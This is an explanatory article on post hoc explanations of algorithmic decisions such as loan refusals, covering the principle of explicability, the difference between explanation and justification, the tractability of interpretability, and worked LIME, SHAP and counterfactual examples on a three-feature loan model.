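# Post hoc explanations of algorithmic decisions, and whether interpretability is mathematically tractable

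## Explaining a decision after it has been made

In machine learning, a post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced after training, using a separate method or text. Banks use trained models to approve or refuse credit, hospitals use them to rank patients, and some courts use them to help judge who is likely to reoffend. People affected by these decisions often want to know the reasons for them, but often nobody who built or bought the model can tell them by inspecting it. The field of explainable AI (XAI) developed in response to this problem, and much of its work is on post hoc explanation.

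People disagree about whether post hoc explanations are good enough. Defenders say these explanations give people what they are owed and are far easier to produce than a real understanding of the model. Some critics reply that the explanations can misdescribe the model, others that even an accurate one doesn't settle whether the decision was right. Meanwhile, mathematicians and computer scientists have been working out which kinds of explanation can be computed, and which are possible at all.

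### What a trained model is

A model is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns an output such as "refuse". Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, mentions age, yearly income and personal liabilities as typical features for credit decisions.

To train a model, developers start with records of past cases, such as old loans and whether they were repaid, and a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. They use an algorithm to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. The algorithm compares the formula's outputs with the records, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The trained model is the formula with its final weights.

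In a simple case people can read the result. Logistic regression, an old standby of credit scoring, multiplies each feature by its weight, adds everything up and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are the features, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. If the weight on income is positive, more income raises the probability, whatever the other features are. This makes logistic regression an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, though Górski adds that some expertise helps.

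A neural network combines the same ingredients in layers. Each unit, or "neuron", takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to it and passes the result to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the layers of an image model come to respond to edges, then shapes, then faces, without anyone coding those patterns in. The largest networks have billions of weights or more. *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, by Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol, names two usual reasons why a model is a "black box", secrecy and complexity. A company may keep the weights secret from outsiders, but complexity is a problem for the makers too. They can inspect every weight, but a single weight deep in the network means nothing by itself, and the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others.

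In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. He writes that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that in, whereas nobody knows at a precise level why a language model picks one word over another. He describes such systems as "grown more than they are built". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading lab now has a team working out what its own AI is doing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic.

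Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic. Its working hypothesis is that networks are much more legible than researchers had believed. Preliminary audits of one language model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90 percent of the neuron responses have one main function and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had interpreted about 1.7 percent of neurons, though in an older model and with weaker tools. This is a big change if it holds up, but knowing what a neuron responds to is still not enough to know whom a model will refuse.

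Lenders do not have to use opaque models, and Górski reports that they often prefer simple ones their staff can work with. Amodei names mortgage assessment as a field where the newer systems are not used, because they are opaque and the law requires decisions to be explainable. A lender who wants to use an opaque model has to get the explanation from a source other than the model.

### Before and after, one case and all cases

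Ex ante understanding means knowing how a model will treat cases before it decides them. A post hoc explanation doesn't require this knowledge, because someone starts with the model's output in a particular case and then tries to explain it.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) uses a medical example to show how ex ante understanding differs from post hoc explanation. A model estimates the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die, and doctors use the estimate to decide whom to admit. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often than others because their hospital had put them in intensive care. The model has only the correlation, so it gives asthmatics a lower risk, and a doctor who trusted it would send them home. Anyone who understood the model ex ante would catch this error before the first patient arrived. Doctors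 with only post hoc explanations would discover it only if someone questioned an asthmatic's score and the explanation mentioned asthma. Adams considers this error easy to spot and fix. More worryingly, the model may contain any number of other errors, and a doctor who uses it knowing this is already acting irresponsibly.

Post hoc explanation still attracts people because it only has to account for one case. A model with 30 yes/no features has more than a billion possible cases, and understanding it ex ante means accounting for all of them, which nobody will manage unless a short rule covers them all.

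The line between transparent models and black boxes is not sharp. Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol point out that a decision tree, a flow chart of yes/no questions, is transparent in principle, but that people can't follow a very large one and so extract rules or examples from it, much as they would from a black box. Understanding also depends on the observer. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) accounts for this by defining interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision.

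Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a bank telling an applicant that being 55 contributed 40 percent towards the rejection (Górski invented the figures). A global explanation covers the whole model, for example by stating how much yearly income counts across all applicants. Both can be post hoc, since a method can summarise an entire model after training as well as a single output. Both leave things out. Freiesleben and König (2023) observe in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that a developer can manipulate a local explanation while hardly changing the model's overall behaviour, and that a global explanation can be so general that it hides bad behaviour in particular cases.

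An explanation is faithful when it matches how the model reached its output. An interpretable model's explanation is faithful because the rule people read is the rule that produces the output. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method and is not guaranteed to be faithful, so Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol consider such explanations unsuitable when the stakes are high.

### The principle of explicability

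The demand that AI be explicable got its best-known formulation in 2018 from AI4People, a European initiative with a committee of twelve experts under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared the 47 principles in six existing sets of ethical principles for AI with the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice. Those four covered most of what the six documents contained, but missed a concern that appeared in all of them under different names, such as transparency, intelligibility and accountability. The paper combined these into a fifth principle, explicability, which consists of intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

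Knowing how a model works is separate from knowing who is responsible for it. An engineer could describe every weight in a credit model without naming anyone responsible for it, and a bank could name a responsible director who doesn't know how the model works.

Floridi and colleagues argue that explicability enables the other four principles. In their view, people must understand what AI is doing to tell whether it is doing good or harm. People must also know "how AI would act instead of us" to keep their autonomy when they hand over a decision. Justice requires that someone be able to hold developers and users to account after a bad outcome, which takes some understanding of why the outcome arose.

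Post hoc explanation can show why a bad outcome arose, but deciding whether to delegate a decision requires at least a rough understanding of the process beforehand. In their recommendations, Floridi and colleagues lean towards the former, saying that individuals should be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially when something has gone wrong. A defender of post hoc explanation can therefore find good support in the recommendation, but much less in the argument from autonomy.

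The European Commission's expert group on AI included explicability as a principle in its ethics guidelines, but some ethicists, whose case Adams sets out, doubt that it is a principle at all. Ursin and colleagues derive the duty to explain from the four older principles of medical ethics, since informed consent already obliges a doctor to say how an assessment came about and justice already entitles the patient to appeal. Cortese and colleagues add that something that only serves other principles is a condition for meeting them rather than a principle itself. Adams replies that the principles of medical ethics never had to be ultimate, because their role is to mediate between moral theory and clinical decisions, and explicability can do that too. The dispute matters little for judging post hoc explanations, since both sides value explicability for what it allows people to do and would therefore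 fault an explanation that allows them to do none of it.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation of a decision gives the actual reasons for it, whereas a justification gives reasons that show the decision to be right or acceptable, whatever caused it. Freiesleben and König make this distinction in nearly the same words, and Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* likewise notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision-making process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it, but her own reason is that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company explains why she acted, but the reduction in child obesity is what justifies the tax.

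Whether an explanation is accurate is also separate from whether the reason it gives is a good one when a model makes the decision. A lender may give a respectable reason for refusing a loan when the model relied on something else, or may describe the model's workings accurately and reveal a reason that nobody should accept. Freiesleben and König complain that some supposed explainers have no access to the model beyond the single prediction they are meant to explain, so they can offer only plausible reasons.

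Views differ on what a justification must cover. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that it concerns the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it may affect: whether the model is reliable, and whether using it is fair and legitimate. They think developers and decision-making authorities should show that the model is reliable, because an ordinary applicant cannot be expected to test it. They acknowledge Dishaw's opposing view that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. Górski wants the legal right to an explanation to include a justification, because technical detail alone does little to help a borrower.

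### Two questions about tractability

"Is interpretability mathematically tractable?" sounds like one question, but it can be about cost or about existence.

Even when an explanation of the wanted kind exists, finding it may take too much computation. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n² for n features. Checking every combination of n yes/no features takes longer than any polynomial allows as n grows, because there are 2ⁿ combinations. For 60 features, n² is 3,600 and 2ⁿ is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need more than 36 years. Some models and some kinds of explanation allow shortcuts, and complexity theory studies when such shortcuts exist. In practice people often accept an approximate answer. Huang and Grote say that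 counterfactual explanations ("a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher") take little computation, and it is possible to search for one without looking inside the model.

A short, complete explanation of a model may not exist, and faster computers cannot change that. Consider models with 20 yes/no features and two possible outputs. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different cases, and a complete description of a model must determine its output for each one. Since each output can take two values, there are 2^1,048,576 possible models. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 24,000 bits, so it can carry at most 2^24,000 different messages. Almost all of the possible models therefore have no complete one-page description in any language or code.

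This counting argument is weaker for actual lenders' models, because training does not pick models at random, and a credit model that follows a few regularities may well have a short description. Still, nobody can guarantee an explanation that is both short and complete for every model. Freiesleben and König reach much the same conclusion without counting. They argue that researchers allow models to be as complex as they like but require explanations to be simple, so the explanations cannot be faithful to every aspect of the model. They do not consider this a failure. Each method describes one aspect, and a user who wants to understand more of the model needs several methods.

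An exact explanation of a model's decision may exist but take far too much computation to find. A list of feature scores for the same model may take only milliseconds to compute but still not tell the applicant what they wanted to know.

### A small loan model

These distinctions are easier to test on a model that fits on a page. Suppose that a bank decides loans from three yes/no features: whether the applicant's income is high, whether the payment record is clean, and whether the account is old. The model approves when income is high and either the record is clean or the account is old (or both). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

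approve = income AND (record OR account)

and it gives these outputs:

| High income | Clean record | Old account | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

Anyone who reads the rule understands the whole model ex ante, which most people can't hope to do with a real model. They can also check whether a post hoc explanation is faithful by comparing it with the rule.

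An applicant for a bank loan has a high income, a missed payment on record and a new account, written (1, 0, 0) in the table's order. The model refuses the loan.

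## A refused loan explained by a local model and by Shapley values

Suppose nobody at the bank can read the rule that refused the applicant with a high income, a missed payment and a new account. The staff can still enter applicants into the model and see which ones it approves. That is enough to produce a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each feature's part in the output. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods, both run altered versions of the applicant through the model and calculate the scores from its outputs.

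### A straight line near the applicant

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight.

LIME makes altered copies of the case by changing some of its features at random. It enters each copy into the model and records the output. It then fits a simple formula, usually a linear one, to these outputs, giving more weight to errors on copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

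Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the bank's model, and the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of features in the explanation, since nobody can take in hundreds of coefficients.

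The loan model has three features and eight possible applicants, so it needs neither the cap nor the random sampling. If all eight count equally, the best linear formula is

g = −0.25 + 0.75 · income + 0.25 · record + 0.25 · account

Each coefficient here is a difference between two approval rates. The model approves three of the four applicants with a high income and none of the four with a low one, so the coefficient for income is 0.75. It approves two of the four with a clean record and one of the four without, so the coefficient for the record is 0.25. The coefficient for the account is calculated the same way.

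If we fit the formula only to the applicant and the three people who differ from them in one feature, the coefficients become 0 for income and 1 for each of the others. This is because the applicant would still be refused with a lower income, but would get the loan with either a clean record or an old account. Income mattered most in the earlier fit and doesn't matter at all in this one, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

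Both formulas correctly summarize the cases they cover, but both are wrong elsewhere. The wide formula outputs 0.5 for the refused applicant, where the model outputs 0, its largest error on any of the eight cases. The narrow formula is exact for its four cases but outputs 2 for someone with a low income, a clean record and an old account, whom the model refuses.

LIME's weights usually put it somewhere between these extremes. If D² is the number of features in which two people differ, every difference multiplies the weight by the same factor, exp(−1/σ²), and the coefficients depend on that factor:

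| Weight factor for each difference | Income | Record | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all eight count equally) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Income ranks first until the factor drops to about 0.41, and last below that. The bank's model doesn't determine which factor to use. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data. Gaudel et al. (2022) found in *s-LIME* that LIME's software for tabular data had a default width with no justification. When they reduced the width to 0.1 on a wine classification task, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero.

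Because LIME generates its copies at random, two runs on the same case can also give different coefficients. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proved that with enough copies the explanation settles on a fixed value. But that value still depends on the width, so even a repeatable explanation can rest on an arbitrary choice.

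Even with a good width, the coefficients apply to only one applicant. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine two applicants, Steve, who is refused, and Stacey. The same model would give them different coefficients, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. They conclude that LIME rationalises a decision rather than explaining it. That seems too harsh for the narrow formula above, which correctly describes what the model does when one of the applicant's features changes. The criticism would be fair if a bank passed off Steve's coefficients as its lending policy.

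Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model bends sharply even close to the case, and they suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. That check would not help much in choosing a width for the loan model. The narrow formula fits its four cases perfectly. The wide one accounts for 73 percent of the variance in its eight, which looks respectable even though the formula is badly wrong about the applicant in question.

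### Sharing out the difference from the average

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) replaces the choice of width with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains of a joint effort among its participants. Each participant gets the average of what they add when they join, over every order in which the group could have formed. Several researchers later applied this rule to models, with features in place of people. Lundberg and Lee (2017) then brought those methods and LIME into one framework, which they named SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

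To use the rule, someone has to say what a model outputs when only some features have "joined". SHAP's answer is an average. For a set S of features, the value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S are fixed at the applicant's values and the rest vary. The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is what feature i adds to S, and the fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

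If all eight possible applicants are equally likely, v(S) comes straight from the table of the model's outputs:

| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Applicants who match | Average approval, v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3/8 |
| income | 4 | 3/4 |
| record | 4 | 1/4 |
| account | 4 | 1/4 |
| income and record | 2 | 1/2 |
| income and account | 2 | 1/2 |
| record and account | 2 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

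With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features and 1/6 when it contains one of them. The scores are therefore

income: 1/3 · (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 · (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/6 · (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 · (0 − 0) = +5/24

record: 1/3 · (1/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 · (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/6 · (0 − 1/4) + 1/3 · (0 − 1/2) = −7/24

and the account gets −7/24 as well, since the model treats it exactly like the record. The three scores add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is the gap between the average approval of 3/8 and this applicant's 0. In words, the high income counted in the applicant's favour, and the missed payment and the new account together outweighed it.

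Lundberg and Lee's main argument for these scores is a uniqueness theorem that builds on older results in game theory. It states that only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the starting average add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever the other features are, its score in the first model must be at least as high. Lundberg and Lee conclude that LIME with its usual weights must violate local accuracy or consistency. The wide formula above violates local accuracy, because it outputs 0.5 for an applicant to whom the model gives 0.

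The difference also affects the ranking. For a linear formula with independent features, the Shapley score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. The wide formula therefore gives +9/24 for income and −3/24 for each of the others. Income has the largest of these scores, but the smallest of the SHAP scores computed from the same eight applicants.

### Compared with whom?

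The theorem gives a unique set of scores only after someone has chosen v(S), and v(S) depends on which people the averages cover. The assumption that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common was convenient, but it isn't true of any real bank's customers.

A bank might reasonably compare a refused applicant with people it approved. If the approved applicant has a high income, a clean record and a new account, only the record differs, so it gets the whole score of −1. If the approved applicant has a missed payment and an old account, the account gets −1 and the record gets 0. If the approved applicant has both a clean record and an old account, the record and the account each get −1/2. Income gets 0 every time because everyone the model approves has a high income, so the explanation no longer shows that income counted in the refused applicant's favour.

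The same thing happens with more realistic credit models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and looked at a declined applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. The late payments were the main reason for the low score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had barely passed, but revolving credit use was the main reason when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories.

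This matters for lenders' letters to refused borrowers. US law entitles these borrowers to the "principal reasons" for the decision, and official guidance lets lenders choose how to select them. One of its examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and another compares them with all applicants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest shares. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a reference at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature, well inside the approved range. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the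 passing score, because the lender has to tell people where they fell short of approval.

They also show how splitting a joint effect can hide a useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the letter would give the borrower no reason to check it.

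Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this example but fail in others. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither factor gets any of the blame. The Shapley rule at least divides the blame between them. A lender therefore has to decide what the scores are for before choosing how to calculate them.

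The scores also depend on how the unfixed features vary. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) using people who share the applicant's fixed features, but to keep the calculation manageable they usually fill in the rest as though the features were independent. That can create people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old bank account, and the model's output for them affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that v(S) is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and that the two ways of filling in the features agree only when the features are independent.

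### Queries, background data and computing time

Both methods require query access to the model, the ability to enter any case and read the output, but not access to its weights. A bank that buys its model from a vendor may have only query access. LIME for tabular data also needs training data, or at least a summary of it, to generate realistic copies of the case. SHAP needs a background dataset of people to average over.

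LIME needs a moderate number of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on an ordinary laptop in 2016. Explaining a prediction by an image network took about ten minutes.

Computing exact Shapley values requires an output for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features. Sudjianto and Burakov kept this number small by grouping all the features into six blocks. They then needed 64 model calls for each reference applicant, or 3,200 for each declined applicant, since they used 50 references.

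With many separate features an exact calculation is out of reach, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, treating each subset of features as a data point. The weight of a subset S is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. This favours very small and very large subsets: with ten features, a subset of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. LIME's weights, by contrast, simply decline with distance from the case. Kernel SHAP can leave out many of the subsets and still get a reasonable estimate, and it shortens the averages by drawing a limited number of rows from the background data.

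Some models allow shortcuts. The multiplication used above on the wide formula works for any linear model with independent features, and a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP handles models built from decision trees. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that LIME takes more computation than SHAP where TreeSHAP applies. Without a shortcut, SHAP can be slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit cases, using 100 background rows and 1,024 subsets. That is roughly ten seconds per case, which is fine for one letter but slow for a lender that wants to check every decision several times.

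### When explanations of the same case disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them thought raw scores couldn't be compared between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

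Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on several models and datasets. For a neural network trained on defendants' reoffending scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with 20 features. Random sampling can't be the main cause, because the researchers either ran the methods until extra samples made little difference or used far more samples than usual. But LIME and Kernel SHAP don't always conflict. On images they agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90.

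Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. Kernel SHAP was a popular favourite, chosen in two thirds of the disagreements involving it.

Tests of which explanation is more faithful can also conflict. For example, an applicant might have a low income, a missed payment and a new account, and an explanation might attribute the refusal to the low income. A low income guarantees refusal in the loan model, so the explanation passes a test of whether the named feature is enough to produce the output. Raising the income alone would not get the loan approved, so the explanation fails a test of whether changing the named feature changes the output. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests of these kinds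 can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that each test checks a different claim about the model, and that whoever uses the explanation must first decide which claim it makes.

More recent work on credit data finds the same pattern. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and ranked the features by their average importance. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. Owning a home ranked first in LIME but eleventh in SHAP. Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a letter with room for three or four reasons would take them from the top of the ranking, where the methods diverge.

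Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP can also explain the same decision differently from one run to the next. They explained one refused loan twice, changing only the random seed. One run ranked the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest, while the other ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. On a larger credit dataset, with a neural network, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of the pairs of runs, but on two smaller datasets it stayed the same in about 96 percent of runs. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

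Other researchers are less worried. According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of background data hardly matters unless the data are skewed or someone has manipulated them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting a numerical feature into bands. Using three coarse bands shifted about 5 percent of SHAP's total score, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, but the top never changed. These results fit Hwang and colleagues' better than they seem to, because the scores in their experiments also moved very little between runs. But the applicant sees only the ranking, and a tiny change in scores can reorder features that are nearly tied.

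Some explanations differ because the models they explain differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same person, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, the top three features were not the same. Both explanations can be right, because two models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons. A lender that replaces its model may therefore have to give new reasons for an unchanged decision.

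Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. This would warn an applicant when the order of the reasons is mostly noise, but stable results don't prove that the explanation answers the right question. When Hwang and colleagues condensed the background data into a few typical profiles, a common way to save time, the results varied much less between runs. But on the larger credit dataset, the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full background data.

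## Counterfactual explanations and the case for explaining without understanding

An applicant given feature scores still has to work out what to do. SHAP gave the missed payment and the new account −7/24 each, but those scores don't show whether fixing only one would be enough to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularised this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. They wanted people to receive such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human was involved.

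The idea of counterfactual explanation has roots in the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this condition to explanation: a fact explains someone's belief if they would give up the belief if the fact were different. In their example, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust but doesn't justify it. A counterfactual explanation of a model's output can likewise be true even if the output depends on something it shouldn't.

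### The nearest applicant with a different output

Wachter and colleagues turned the training of a model around. Instead of adjusting the weights to fit past cases, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the case until the output is the one the applicant wanted. Formally, they look for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the real applicant, y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises x′ for missing the desired output, and the second keeps x′ as close to x as possible. λ sets the weight of the first term. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

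Everything then depends on what "near" means, since income comes in pounds and account age in years. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues proposed

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Suppose that gap is £10,000 for income and four years for account age. Then £5,000 more income and an account two years older both cost 0.5. A feature that varies a lot between people is cheap to change, and a few extreme values hardly affect the scale.

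The formula uses absolute differences because people understand a change to one feature more easily than small changes to ten. With squared differences, the penalty is 4 for changing one feature by two units but only 2 for changing two features by one unit each, so the search spreads its changes across more features. With absolute differences, the penalty is 2 in both cases, and the search tends to concentrate its changes on the few features that affect the output most.

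Wachter and colleagues showed how much this matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. For one Black student with a low prediction, the three distances they tried gave these answers:

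| | Grade average | LSAT score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual student | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, no scaling | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

American grade averages normally stop at 4, so nobody could reach the 5.3 in the second row. The last row is easy to put into words: if you had scored 33.5 on the LSAT and been white, the model would have predicted an average grade for you.

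With the recommended distance, the counterfactuals for both Black students in the group included a change of race, and those for the three white students did not. This is direct evidence that the network treated the Black students differently because of their race. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't prove race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the output depends on. They recommend using statistics on many decisions, rather than explanations of single ones, to find systematic bias.

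### Two answers for one applicant

The loan model is small enough to search by hand. Only three people differ in one feature from the refused applicant, who had a high income, a missed payment and a new account. The model refuses the one with a low income and approves the other two. So there are two nearest counterfactuals, and the bank could truthfully send either sentence:

- You would have got the loan with a clean payment record.
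- You would have got the loan with an older account.

Wachter and colleagues want an explanation to help people understand why they got the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different one in future. Each of the two sentences serves some of these aims but not others.

Suppose the applicant paid on time and the missed payment was recorded by mistake. The counterfactual about the payment record points to the error. Wachter and colleagues have this use in mind when they discuss contesting decisions. A company may hold tens of thousands of facts about a person, and a counterfactual picks out one that mattered and is worth checking. But an applicant who receives only the counterfactual about the account's age has no reason to check the payment record, and may wait years for the account to age when a phone call would have corrected the error.

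If the missed payment is real, the applicant can't undo it, so only the sentence about the account gives them something to act on. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual may show that the decision rested on facts that are correct and impossible to change, even when changing something else would also have altered the outcome. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which their search can supply because it starts from several random points and may end in different places.

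Neither sentence mentions income, although the model approves nobody without a high one. If an applicant moves to part-time work while waiting for the account to age, the bank may refuse them again. Both sentences were true only if everything else stayed the same, and in real life one change often brings others. Wachter and colleagues made this simplification on purpose. A clerical error in one entry usually doesn't affect the others, so treating the features as independent suits someone checking their file. They also thought it extremely hard to build an accurate model of how such facts influence each other and explain it to the public. Both points are fair, but they support using counterfactuals to contest a decision much more than to plan for a future one. For planners, Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual if the applicant meets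 its terms within a set time.

A bank could also break the tie between the two counterfactuals without anyone noticing. If most of its customers have clean records, the typical gap from the median is zero, and the distance formula divides by zero. The bank then has to choose its own weight for a change in the record. If it sets this above the weight for an older account, the older account becomes the only "nearest" counterfactual, and the applicant with the mistaken missed payment is never told that correcting the record would have changed the decision.

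### Why this is easier than understanding the model

The case for post hoc explanation rests largely on how little it takes. A counterfactual concerns only one applicant and the applicants nearby. Of the billion or more possible cases with 30 yes/no features, only 4,525 differ from a given applicant in one, two or three features, and a computer can try them all in moments. (Some models have no counterfactual that close, and finding the smallest change can then take far more work.)

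A counterfactual explanation fits in a sentence, and the recipient doesn't need to know how the model works to understand it. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that the neural networks of 2017 already had more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory. They doubted that the logic of such a network could ever be explained in terms people understand, and they worried that a law requiring such an explanation would ban many standard methods.

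An explanation produced after the decision also leaves the model unchanged, so nobody has to retrain it or accept worse predictions. *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) describes a common belief that developers must choose between a model that performs well and a transparent one. Explaining decisions afterwards avoids that choice. The applicant sees neither the weights nor other customers' data, which protects the company's trade secrets and the other customers' privacy.

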